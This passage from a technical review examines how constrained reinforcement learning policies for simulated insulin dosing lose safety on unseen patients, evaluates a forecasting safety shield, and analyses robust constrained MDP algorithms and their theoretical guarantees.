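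| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change (points) | Change in risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | +1.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | +2.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | +2.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | +2.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | +1.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | +1.8 |
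| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | −0.4 |

The paper gives a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirement. Seven of the eight algorithms meet both thresholds on the training patients, but none of those seven meets either on the unseen patients. Under CPO, unseen patients spend about two and a half more hours a day outside the range than training patients do.

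The paper's text and the conference slides by Kwon and colleagues both give the reduction as "more than 10%". That is correct for the average of the seven algorithms, 10.4 points, but not for RCPO or TRPO-Lag. PCPO never learned the task. It would be the safest of the eight if judged only by the gap, but its patients spend more than 60% of their time outside the range.

The algorithms' scores are also closer together on unseen patients. They range from 82.8% to 89.4% on the training patients (leaving out PCPO), but only from 74.1% to 77.7% on unseen patients. CUP and FOCOPS, the two best in training, dropped the most. Much of the difference in training scores seems to have come from skill with patient 1, and a designer who picked an algorithm by its training score would have gained little on unseen patients.

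*Time in range*, a paper on measuring glucose control, lists clinical targets from 2019 for most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes: more than 70% of time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 25% above 180 mg/dL. A time in range of 75% therefore meets the first target, and all seven algorithms still meet it on average. The target for low glucose is harder to check. Unshielded CPO on type 1 patients had a time in range of 81.7%, with 12.4% low-glucose events and 0.3% high-glucose events. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the event rates can't be the shares of time below and above the range. If the low-glucose rate is close to the share of time below 70 mg/dL, that share is well over the 4% target.

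As with the dry and wet floors, these averages can hide bad cases: CPO's 76.7% could include a few patients in serious trouble.

### Is it the patient or the longer test?

Both the patient and the episode length changed between training and testing. Errors can build up more over a seven-day test episode than over a one-day training episode, so some of the loss might be unrelated to patient physiology. The slides list the two changes separately, as "parameter generalization" and "horizon generalization", but the main results include no experiment that varies only one of them.

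Kwon and colleagues say in an appendix that their results on the training patients also come from seven-day episodes. This seems to apply to the comparison in the table. If so, both columns use the same test length, and the difference between them is due to the patients. The effect of the longer horizon is then unmeasured, since measuring it would require a one-day clinical score on the same patient.

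Another confound is that patient 1 may be easier to treat than the other nine. Testing this would require training a policy on each of the other patients and measuring how well it does on that same patient. If the best possible score for patient 7 were 80%, for example, a policy from patient 1 that scored 76% there would have lost only 4 points because of the change of patient. The benchmark has no policies trained on the other patients for this comparison. It also has no policy trained on several patients at once, so it doesn't show how far domain randomization would have closed the gap.

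### Fitting a forecast to the patient

The proposed remedy is a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose with a model called the Basis-Adaptive Neural ODE (BA-NODE). A neural ODE is a network that outputs a rate of change, which a numerical solver integrates over time. BA-NODE uses several neural ODEs, shared by all patients. Given a window of recent history, each one produces a candidate glucose path for the next two hours, called a basis trajectory. The forecast is a weighted sum of the basis trajectories, and only the weights differ from patient to patient.

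BA-NODE builds on function encoders, which represent an unknown function as a weighted sum of learned functions. *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs* (2024) used neural ODEs as the learned functions, so that a few weights can represent a change in a system's physics. BA-NODE adds an encoder for the patient's history, because the effect of a meal depends on what the patient has eaten and injected in the past few hours.

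To find the weights $w$, the model takes earlier windows from the same patient, for which the outcome is already known. It puts what each basis function would have forecast into a matrix $G$ and the observed glucose changes into a vector $y$, and solves

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \|Gw - y\|^2 + \kappa \|w\|^2.$$

This is regularized least squares. The first term penalizes errors in reproducing the patient's data, and the second, with strength $\kappa$, penalizes large weights. Solving for the weights takes one step of linear algebra, so no network needs retraining.

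This small example omits the $\kappa$ term and uses two basis functions and two past events. Each number is a change in glucose in mg/dL.

| Event | Basis 1 | Basis 2 | Observed in this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose of insulin | −20 | −40 | −50 |
| A meal | 0 | +30 | +30 |

The weights have to satisfy

$$-20\,w_1 - 40\,w_2 = -50, \qquad 30\,w_2 = 30,$$

so $w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0.5$. Now the policy proposes a larger dose, for which the basis functions forecast −30 and −60. The fitted forecast is $0.5 \times (-30) + 1 \times (-60) = -75$. If the patient is at 140 mg/dL, the dose would take them to 65, which is too low. A model that gave both basis functions a weight of 0.5 would forecast a drop of 45, to a comfortable 95, and let the dose through.

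The fit depends on what the recent data contain, just as the friction estimate did. Suppose the record held only the meal. The fit would still give $w_2 = 1$, but the data would not constrain $w_1$, because basis 1 does not respond to meals. The $\kappa$ term would then set $w_1$ to zero, the smallest weight that fits. The forecast for the larger dose would be a drop of 60, to 80 mg/dL, but the patient's glucose would actually fall to 65.

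In the full model, each trajectory has 24 five-minute steps and there are many past windows, so there are far more equations than weights, and no set of weights fits them all exactly. Kwon and colleagues tested whether the weights carry information about the individual patient by computing 20 sets of weights for each of 90 virtual patients. Matching each set to the patient with the most similar average weights identified the right patient 32% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

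On test patients, fitted weights lowered the average forecast error by only 1% to 10% compared with one fixed set of weights per diabetes setting. Most of the model's accuracy must therefore come from the shared basis functions and the history encoder, which also uses the patient's recent readings.

### From forecast to shield

What the shield does at each decision depends on the current glucose reading.

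- Below 60 mg/dL it strongly favours a rescue meal of about 15 g of carbohydrate and penalizes any insulin. No forecast is involved.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL the forecasts are off.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the few bolus sizes that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalizes a pair if the forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

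A fixed rule also penalizes all but the two smallest bolus levels whenever glucose is between 70 and 180. When the shield has too little history to forecast, such as at the start with a new patient, only the fixed rules apply.

The shield adds the penalty, a negative number, to the logarithm of the action's probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The policy draws its action from the new distribution. If no pair looks dangerous, the forecast check leaves the probabilities unchanged.

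The shield's predictive checks flagged about 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven algorithms that had learned the task. Each check runs the model for many candidate actions, so evaluating PPO-Lag took 434 seconds with the shield and about 11 without it. That is fast enough for advice every five minutes, but a robot that makes decisions many times a second would need a much faster version.

### What the shield recovered

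The next table shows how time in range changes for unseen patients when the shield is on. The last column shows the change in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, which measures how much glucose varies.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Change in variability, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
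| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The 13% to 14% gains in the paper's abstract come from CPO and PPO-Lag in one setting, type 2 diabetes with a pump. In the other settings, these two algorithms gained between 4.5 and 8.1 points. For type 1 diabetes, the average gain stated in the text is 6.1 points, but the eight algorithms' gains average 4.5. Excluding CUP and PCPO, which did not gain, brings the average close to 6.1.

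By a rough comparison, the shield closes the gap for CPO, PPO-Lag, CRPO and RCPO. Their shielded scores, averaged over the three settings, are close to or above their unshielded scores on the training patients. CPO reaches 86.9%, compared with 87.3% on the training patients, and PPO-Lag reaches 86.8%, compared with 85.3%. CUP reaches only 79.3%, ten points below its training level, while FOCOPS stays about eight points short and TRPO-Lag nearly four. The comparison is rough because the unshielded baselines for the shield results are somewhat higher than the scores in the gap table. For CPO, they average 79.1% rather than 76.7%.

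There is another reason to be cautious about the size of the gains, though the shield does seem to help most algorithms. Kwon and colleagues ran it again across all three settings in a stress test of patient compliance. When patients followed all the advice, as in the main experiments, CPO gained only 3.5 points and PPO-Lag 5.6, compared with averages of 7.8 and 8.9 in the main results. The gains were smaller even though the test used the penalty that gave each algorithm the highest time in range. When patients followed only half the advice, CPO gained 3.6 points and PPO-Lag 5.0.

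Without a pump, glucose varied more with the shield for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. The authors attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly when it is close to dangerous. Consistent with this explanation, PPO-Lag's low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4% with the shield, while its high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System* gives 36% as the clinical upper limit for variability. With the shield, PPO-Lag and RCPO stayed under this limit, and TRPO-Lag was just above it at 36.4%.

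### Where a fixed rule did better

The study also tested a shield that imitates the safety features of commercial insulin pumps and makes no forecasts. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue meal and blocks insulin. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin. If glucose is above 250 and little insulin is active, it forces a dose.

This rule almost always kept patients in range for less time than the predictive shield did, and often for less time than no shield at all. With PPO-Lag on type 1 patients, time in range was 78.7% unshielded, 73.2% under the rule and 85.8% under the predictive shield. The paper attributes this to a cycle in which a forced dose lowers glucose too far, the rule then triggers a meal, and glucose rises again.

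But the rule was better at preventing low glucose, the more acute danger. It left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and setting. For CPO on type 1 patients, the low-glucose rate was 12.4% without a shield, 5.5% with the predictive shield and 1.8% with the rule. However, the high-glucose rate rose from 0.3% without a shield to 7.1% with the rule, compared with 0.2% with the predictive shield. Which shield is safer therefore depends on how much weight each harm gets. On the risk index, which already counts low glucose more heavily, the predictive shield did better here, scoring 3.2 against 6.0 for the rule.

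The rule also achieved a higher time in range than the predictive shield in one case, PCPO on type 2 patients without a pump (47.3% versus 45.4%). The predictive shield only reweights the actions the policy proposes, so it can do little when nearly all of them are bad. The rule avoids this problem because it can override the policy.

### The theorem and the shield as built

The paper proves that a shield of this general kind keeps glucose from going too low, provided its forecasts are good enough. Call a forecaster $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-reliable if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in the forecast. Suppose the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$. Then, with the same probability,

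$$\text{actual glucose} \;\ge\; \text{forecast} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; 70 \text{ mg/dL}$$

throughout the forecast. With a threshold of 80, $\varepsilon$ is 10.

The proof is correct, but its reliability assumption is hard to satisfy because it must hold for a new patient whose physiology was not known in advance. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulator data. In their later analysis of test patients, the average absolute error with fitted weights ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. These averages count errors in both directions, so they do not directly give the chance of a large overestimate, but a margin of 10 is clearly small when the average error is 30. The paper does not estimate $\alpha$ for any patient.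 Conformal prediction, which sets a margin from past forecast errors, is one way to try to estimate it.

The theorem also assumes that the shield removes the actions it does not permit. The actual shield only makes them less likely, with a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 depending on the algorithm. If the policy gives 90% probability to a dangerous dose and 10% to safe alternatives, a penalty of 5 multiplies the weight of the dangerous dose by $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$. The dangerous dose then still has a probability of 5.7%, or about one decision in 17. With a penalty of 10, its probability is 0.04%.

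Screening only the most likely bolus sizes can also lead the algorithm to choose an unlikely one. If the forecast flags every pair it examines, all of them get the penalty, while a bolus size outside the screened set gets none from this check. If a penalty of 10 is applied literally, an unexamined dose with a probability of 1% would become the near-certain choice. The fixed rule on bolus size would catch the larger doses when glucose is in range, but not when glucose is above 180.

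The shield's forecasts are switched off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, leaving control to the policy, because small amounts of noise near the boundary made the shield overreact with repeated, unnecessary rescue meals. The simulator's own gate rejects insulin below 70. But between 70 and 80, where there is least room for a mistake, a policy trained on other patients can still give a small dose.

Even if a shield met every condition, the guarantee would apply to each decision separately, not to a week of treatment as a whole. A week contains 2,016 decisions, so if $\alpha$ were 1%, about 20 of them could lead to low glucose without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not require the patient's state at the end of the forecast to be recoverable.

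All of this evidence comes from simulation. The forecaster learned from trajectories generated by the same simulator, so its basis functions only had to cover the variation in that simulator. Kwon and colleagues describe those trajectories by age group, not by patient, so it is unclear whether the forecaster, unlike the policies, was trained on some of the test patients. The simulator also gives the policy the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Kwon and colleagues say that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and they call for tests on real clinical data before anyone relies on the shield.

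## Policies that satisfy the constraint for every dynamics in a set

The diabetes policies lost safety on new patients after training on only one. A designer who knows roughly how patients or roads vary can instead choose a set of possible dynamics and train a policy that satisfies the constraint for all of them. This is the robust constrained MDP, or robust CMDP:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi, T) \le d.$$

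The policy maximizes its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case cost within the limit. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ usually contains every transition function within some distance (the radius) of a nominal model, which in practice is the simulator.

Russel et al. and Mankowitz et al. both combined robustness with constraints in 2020. Russel et al. used worst-case values in an ordinary learning rule. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen et al. (2025) repeat the objection that the worst-case dynamics change when the policy changes, so this rule may not follow the true gradient of the worst-case value. Newer algorithms aim for provable convergence.

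### Computing the worst case

To train on this problem, an algorithm has to work out how badly the current policy could do. It can do so one step at a time, using the robust Bellman equation. For cost, this is

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the worst-case future cost from state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity after taking action $a$ there, and $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed probabilities for the next state. The algorithm sets all values to zero, then applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. For reward, the equation uses a minimum instead of the maximum.

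*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance of probabilities $p$ from the nominal probabilities $p_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/p_0)$. Suppose the nominal model gives a 10% chance of a collision with a future cost of 10 and a 90% chance of no cost, so the expected future cost is 1. Within a KL radius of 0.02, the collision probability can rise to about 16.5%. Within a radius of 0.1, it can rise to about 26%, so the worst-case expected cost is about 2.6.

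The worst distribution in a KL set has the form

$$p^*(s') \;\propto\; p_0(s')\, \exp\!\big(V(s')/\theta\big),$$

so it shifts probability toward costly states, more strongly when $\theta$ is small. If the nominal model gives a state zero probability, $p^*$ does too, whatever the radius. That is a serious limitation for hidden parameters. A noiseless simulator with fixed friction predicts exactly one next speed, and a KL set around it contains no other. In the braking example, no KL set around $\mu = 0.5$ contains the road with $\mu = 0.3$, however large the radius. The designer would first have to add noise to the nominal model.

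Ma and colleagues use a set that allows any small change $u$ to the probabilities, with $\sum u = 0$ and $\|u\|_2 \le \beta$. The worst case then has a simple form (if one ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative):

$$\max_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') = \sum_{s'} p_0(s')V(s') + \beta\,\|V - \bar V\|_2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of $V$ over all states. The worst-case cost is the nominal cost plus a penalty for how much $V$ varies. This set has the opposite fault to the KL set, because it gives a little probability to states that the system could not physically reach in one step.

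Neither group derives its radius from a range of physical parameters. For one task, Ma and colleagues tried five values between 0.00001 and 0.001 and chose 0.0002 by hand. Larger values made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like a non-robust policy. Ganguly and colleagues list values between 0.02 and 0.1, but their printed evaluation algorithm uses this number as $\theta$, not as the radius. At $\theta = 0.1$, a difference of 1 in future cost multiplies the odds of the worse state by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would raise a 10% chance of collision to above 99.9%. They justify this shortcut by citing a result that every $\theta$ corresponds to some radius, but they don't compute that radius, so it is hard to say how large a change their policies were protected against.

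### Why a price on cost can fail

The dynamics that are worst for reward may not be worst for cost. High rolling resistance slows a delivery vehicle, which lowers its reward, but it also helps the vehicle stop. Low grip barely affects cruising but makes braking much longer. A Lagrangian method for the robust problem therefore has to work with two different worst cases at once:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \min_{T\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,T) - \lambda\Big(\max_{T\in\mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi,T) - d\Big).$$

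With known dynamics, a fixed weight $\lambda$ on the cost combines reward and cost into a single score that standard algorithms can maximize. Ganguly and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a set of possible dynamics, because the two terms are not evaluated under a single transition function.

There is a further problem with the price itself. Compare two orders of choice:

$$\underbrace{\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge0} L(\pi,\lambda)}_{\text{primal}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)}_{\text{dual}}.$$

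The primal problem is the original constrained problem, written so that the policy is chosen first and any violation is then penalized without limit. In the dual problem, the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) is chosen first, and the policy is then optimized for that weight. Strong duality means that the two problems have the same optimal value. It holds for an ordinary CMDP if some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, and it is the usual theoretical justification for searching for a penalty weight. The proof relies on the fact that, with fixed dynamics, one policy can reproduce the average state visits of any mixture of two others. In a robust CMDP, a policy that reproduces the mixture under one transition function may fail to do so under another.

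Ma and colleagues show with a two-state example that strong duality can fail. It can be retold as a machine that earns 1 unit of reward and produces 1 unit of heat on every step it runs. At each running step the controller may request a one-step pause. The request works with a probability $q$ that is unknown but lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5. If the controller requests a pause with probability $x$, the discounted running time is

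$$R(x,q) = \frac{4}{2 + xq}.$$

Reward and heat both equal $R$, but their worst cases differ. Reward is lowest when requests usually work ($q = 0.75$), and heat is highest when they usually fail ($q = 0.25$). Let the heat limit be 1.9. The best policy requests a pause about 42% of the time. Its worst-case heat is exactly 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.73. (A controller that knew $q$ could earn 1.90.)

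| Policy | Worst reward | Worst heat | Score at $\lambda=2$ | Score at $\lambda=2.45$ | Score at $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never requests a pause | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Requests one 42% of the time | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Always requests a pause | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.82 |

The best policy does not score highest at any penalty weight. Below a weight of about 2.45, never pausing scores highest, but it breaks the limit. Above that weight, always requesting a pause scores highest, which respects the limit but gives up a lot of reward. A method that fully optimizes the policy for each weight would jump between these two policies.

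The dual value is 1.755 and the primal value is 1.727, so the gap is about 0.027. The gap of 21/22 printed in the paper comes from a constraint that no policy can meet. The constraint requires 1 unit of discounted rest, but even a machine that always requests a pause is guaranteed only 0.22. The theorem still holds, but its example gives no reason to expect large gaps, because no feasible heat limit for this machine produces a gap above 0.028. Ma and colleagues also note that a gap does not rule out convergence of a Lagrangian method.

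Choosing between policies at random before each episode, as Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, can close the gap. If the machine never pauses in 55% of episodes and always requests pauses in the other 45%, its worst-case heat averages 1.9 and its worst-case reward averages 1.755. But it satisfies the limit only on average across the random choices, and in most episodes it runs without a break.

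### Rectified robust policy optimization

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. It builds on CRPO (one of the eight algorithms in the diabetes study), which reduces cost when the policy breaks the limit and raises reward when it doesn't. RRPO replaces cost and reward with their worst-case values and adds a reward target to keep track of the best acceptable policy found so far. With a small tolerance $\delta$, each iteration does one of three things.

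- If the worst-case cost is above $d + \delta$, it changes the policy to reduce that cost.
- If the cost is acceptable but the worst-case reward is more than $\delta$ below the target, it changes the policy to raise the reward.
- If both are acceptable, it stores the policy and sets the target to the policy's reward.

Taken literally, the third rule leaves the policy unchanged, so the algorithm would stop at the first acceptable policy it found. A working implementation has to keep raising the reward at this point, as CRPO does.

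The change to the policy is the same in either direction apart from the sign. To raise reward, it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q$ is the worst-case reward from the robust Bellman equation. If two actions each have a probability of 50% and their exponents differ by 0.2, the better one goes up to 55%.

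The convergence proof assumes accurate worst-case values and requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability. In a simulator, random starting states can ensure this. After $T$ iterations, the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are both at most about

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right) + \frac{4\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, c.$$

Here $c$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of its members assign to the same event. The constant $\ell$ measures how much the pattern of state visits changes with the dynamics.

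More training does not shrink the second term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\ell = 1$ it equals $40{,}000\,c$. If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, their discounted totals can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $c$ is above 0.0025. An earlier version of the paper left this term out by mistake, which came to light in a public discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview. Ma and colleagues now concede that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer RRPO to plain CRPO, and the argument for RRPO depends on the experiments.

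In the first experiment, an agent crosses a small grid by either a short route past hazards or a longer, safer one. Moves always succeed during training, but 20% of them slip during testing. CRPO learned the short route and RRPO the longer one.

The second experiment changes gravity, a hidden physical parameter, in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car rocks back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Ma and colleagues added a cost of 1 for each step in which the car's speed exceeded 0.06, with a limit of 4 on the discounted total. RRPO and CRPO both satisfied the limit at the training gravity of 0.0025. When gravity rose by 20%, to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO.

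This result is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain it. Mountain Car is deterministic, so a change in gravity moves the car to a different next state with certainty. In the measure that Ma and colleagues use, the distance between the two next-state distributions is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, while the radius of their uncertainty set was 0.0002, so the stronger gravity was far outside the set. The penalty on variation in $V$, with its strength tuned by hand, must have provided the protection by making the policy more cautious in general. It is unclear how well the same strength would work for another parameter or a larger change in gravity.

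### Robust natural policy gradient

Ganguly and colleagues propose robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), which decides what to improve by comparing two numbers. They express the task as a cost $J_0$ to be minimized, such as lost time, and solve

$$\min_\pi \; \max\left\{ \frac{J_0(\pi)}{M},\;\; J_C(\pi) - d + \xi \right\},$$

where both $J_0$ and $J_C$ are worst-case values, $M$ is a large constant and $\xi$ is an optional safety margin. (They write $\lambda$ for $M$, but it is fixed in advance and is not a learned price.) At each iteration RNPG finds the larger of the two terms and reduces it, using the same kind of exponential update as RRPO.

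Suppose $M = 50$, $\xi = 0$ and the task cost is 60, so the first term is 1.2. If the safety cost is 3 above its limit, the second term is larger and RNPG reduces the safety cost. If it is only 0.5 above, the first term is larger, so RNPG reduces the task cost even though the policy still breaks the limit. In the second case, a margin of $\xi = 1$ would raise the second term to 1.5, and RNPG would reduce the safety cost instead.

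Without the margin, the best solution can exceed the limit by up to $2/\big(M(1-\gamma)\big)$. The experiments used $M = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which allows an excess of up to 4. A larger $M$ tightens the bound but slows the proven rate of convergence.

With the margin, Ganguly and colleagues prove that RNPG finds a policy that satisfies the limit exactly and whose task cost is within $\epsilon$ of the best, after a number of iterations proportional to $1/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$. This is stronger than the guarantee for RRPO, which allows a small violation. Their proof needs three assumptions, two of which are more restrictive than they first appear.

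First, the best policy must stay below the limit by at least a known amount $\xi$. But the best policy often reaches the limit, as the braking car did and as the 42% policy does in the machine example. If the designer can't supply such a margin, the method guarantees only that the violation is at most $\epsilon$, and the number of iterations grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

Second, every transition function $p$ in the set must satisfy $\gamma\, p(s'\mid s,a) \le \beta\, p_0(s'\mid s,a)$ for some $\beta < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, no transition probability can be more than about 1% higher than its nominal value, so a 10% chance of a collision could rise only to 10.1%. This is much stricter than the condition Ganguly and colleagues describe, which is that the nominal model must give positive probability to anything that can happen. They didn't enforce the inequality in their experiments, so they tested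 the algorithm outside the conditions of its theorem.

The third assumption is that one policy is optimal from every starting state. Researchers often assume this for robust problems without constraints.

Most of the experiments compare RNPG with EPIRC-PGS, an earlier algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues. EPIRC-PGS estimates the best achievable task result, searches for the policy with the smallest violation at that estimate, and refines the estimate by binary search. The table shows the best policy each algorithm found at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the last row, the constraint value must stay above the threshold instead of below it.

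| Environment | Threshold | RNPG: reward, constraint value | EPIRC-PGS: reward, constraint value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | at most 42.5 | 102.1, 42.2 | 121.2, 48.1 | 49 s against 229 s |
| Frozen lake | at most 52.5 | 109.2, 39.2 | 60.3, 57.7 | 160 s against 561 s |
| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 172.2, 22.1 | 142.5, 55.6 | 177 s against 400 s |
| Random environment | at least 90 | 208.1, 98.7 | 100.6, 108.3 | 78 s against 316 s |

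RNPG met the constraint every time and ran two to five times as fast. It met the constraint only narrowly on the river crossing, where its value of 42.2 would exceed the limit of 42 given in the paper's list of settings. All four environments are tiny, with at most 16 states. The results show that RNPG is good at solving the robust problem, but none of the environments includes a separate test on changed dynamics.

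In a cart-pole experiment, Ganguly and colleagues added noise between 0 and 0.04 to each new state and limited the cost to 200. A non-robust policy earned a reward of 495, but its cost was 295, almost 50% over the limit. Two neural-network versions of their method also earned 495, with costs of 178 and 198. A robust version of CRPO, the method most similar to RRPO, earned 488 at a cost of 213, so protection against the worst case was not enough by itself to keep it within the limit. EPIRC-PGS had a cost of only 54 but failed the task.

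Robustness barely reduced reward in this test. However, the noise was redrawn at every step, whereas a longer pole or a heavier cart would change every step of an episode in a consistent way. The experiment didn't test how the policies would handle such a change.

### A single opponent for reward and cost

RRPO and RNPG evaluate reward and cost under separate worst cases. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrange multiplier on cost and trains the policy against a single opponent, which picks one transition function to make the combined score as bad as possible. The method alternates between updating the policy and updating the opponent, using mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the exponential update above.

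With a single transition function, the combined score is an ordinary return again, so standard tools apply. However, the opponent's choice depends on the current penalty weight on heat. In the machine example, at any weight below 1, the opponent does the most damage by reducing reward. It therefore picks $q = 0.75$, where requests for a pause usually work, which is the safest case for heat. A policy that requests a pause 20% of the time then has a heat of 1.86 and appears to satisfy the limit of 1.9. At $q = 0.25$, its heat would be 1.95, which exceeds the limit.

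Bossens and Nitanda assume that under every transition function in the set, some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, and they state that this implies a zero duality gap. This is true for fixed dynamics. The machine also meets the condition, because always requesting a pause keeps heat at or below 1.78, but it still has a gap. With a single opponent the gap is larger, because the dual value is 1.90, the reward of a controller that knows $q$, while the primal value is still 1.73.

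The algorithm's error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with exact values, and to $1/T^{1/3}$ if it has to estimate them from $T$ samples. In experiments, a practical version did better than a robust variant of PPO-Lag on dynamics from the uncertainty set, on average and in the worst case. The measure was a penalized return that combines reward and cost, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the policy met the constraint.

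### Friction that changes from one stretch to the next

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the set allows every combination of those choices:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

Such a set is called $(s,a)$-rectangular. The literature often describes this setup as a game in which "nature" picks the dynamics anew for each state and action. Ganguly and colleagues note that without such an assumption, computing the worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

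A rectangular set includes dynamics that no single value of a hidden parameter could produce. If a road has one friction value, for example, the set still includes roads that are slippery on one stretch and dry on the next, and roads where friction depends on how hard the driver brakes.

These extra possibilities do no harm in the braking car example, because the worst case is the lowest friction everywhere, which a real road could have. They do matter for the pendulum, whose worst gravity depends on its position. Suppose gravity is either 5 or 9.81 m/s². Under some policy, the pendulum hits the peg in 20% of episodes at either value, always on the way up at 5 and always near the top at 9.81. With a rectangular set, the worst case combines weak gravity on the way up with strong gravity near the top, and the collision rate becomes $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 36\%$. If the limit is 25%, the algorithm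 rejects a policy that is safe at both possible values.

Rectangular sets also remove the benefit of learning about the environment, so training against one does not reward a policy for testing the brakes. A test brake gives information about the friction in one state, but the set allows a different friction in the next.

Researchers have proposed several less pessimistic sets. In an $s$-rectangular set, nature chooses once per state for all actions together, so friction no longer depends on how hard the driver brakes, but it can still change along the road. In a $d$-rectangular set, nature chooses a few shared factors that determine the dynamics in all states. This is closer to a hidden parameter, though it requires dynamics that are linear in those factors. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed coupled sets, in which the dynamics can depart from the nominal model only a limited number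 of times. These sets suit rare faults better than friction, since a slippery road departs from the nominal model at every step.

The most direct alternative is a parametric set, which contains only the transition functions $T(\cdot \mid s,a,\phi)$ for $\phi$ in a given range. The worst case is hard to compute in general, but with one or two parameters the designer can simulate the policy at a grid of values and take the highest cost. For the pendulum this gives the correct 20%. This does not guarantee the cost at values between the grid points, and the number of simulations grows quickly with the number of parameters. RNPG could use such a grid because it only needs a way to compute the worst-case cost, but its convergence proof would no longer apply, since the proof relies on choosing the worst probabilities separately for each state. For small finite models, the 2025 work on satisfiability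 and probabilistic model checking handles parametric families directly.

A parametric set removes the excess pessimism but does not restore strong duality. The machine's set is already parametric, with a single unknown, $q$, that affects only one action in one state. The example still has a duality gap.

### Dynamics outside the set

The guarantee does not apply if the true parameter lies outside the set, and the policy may then have no safety margin. For example, the braking policy that was safe down to $\mu = 0.5$ crashed at $\mu = 0.3$.

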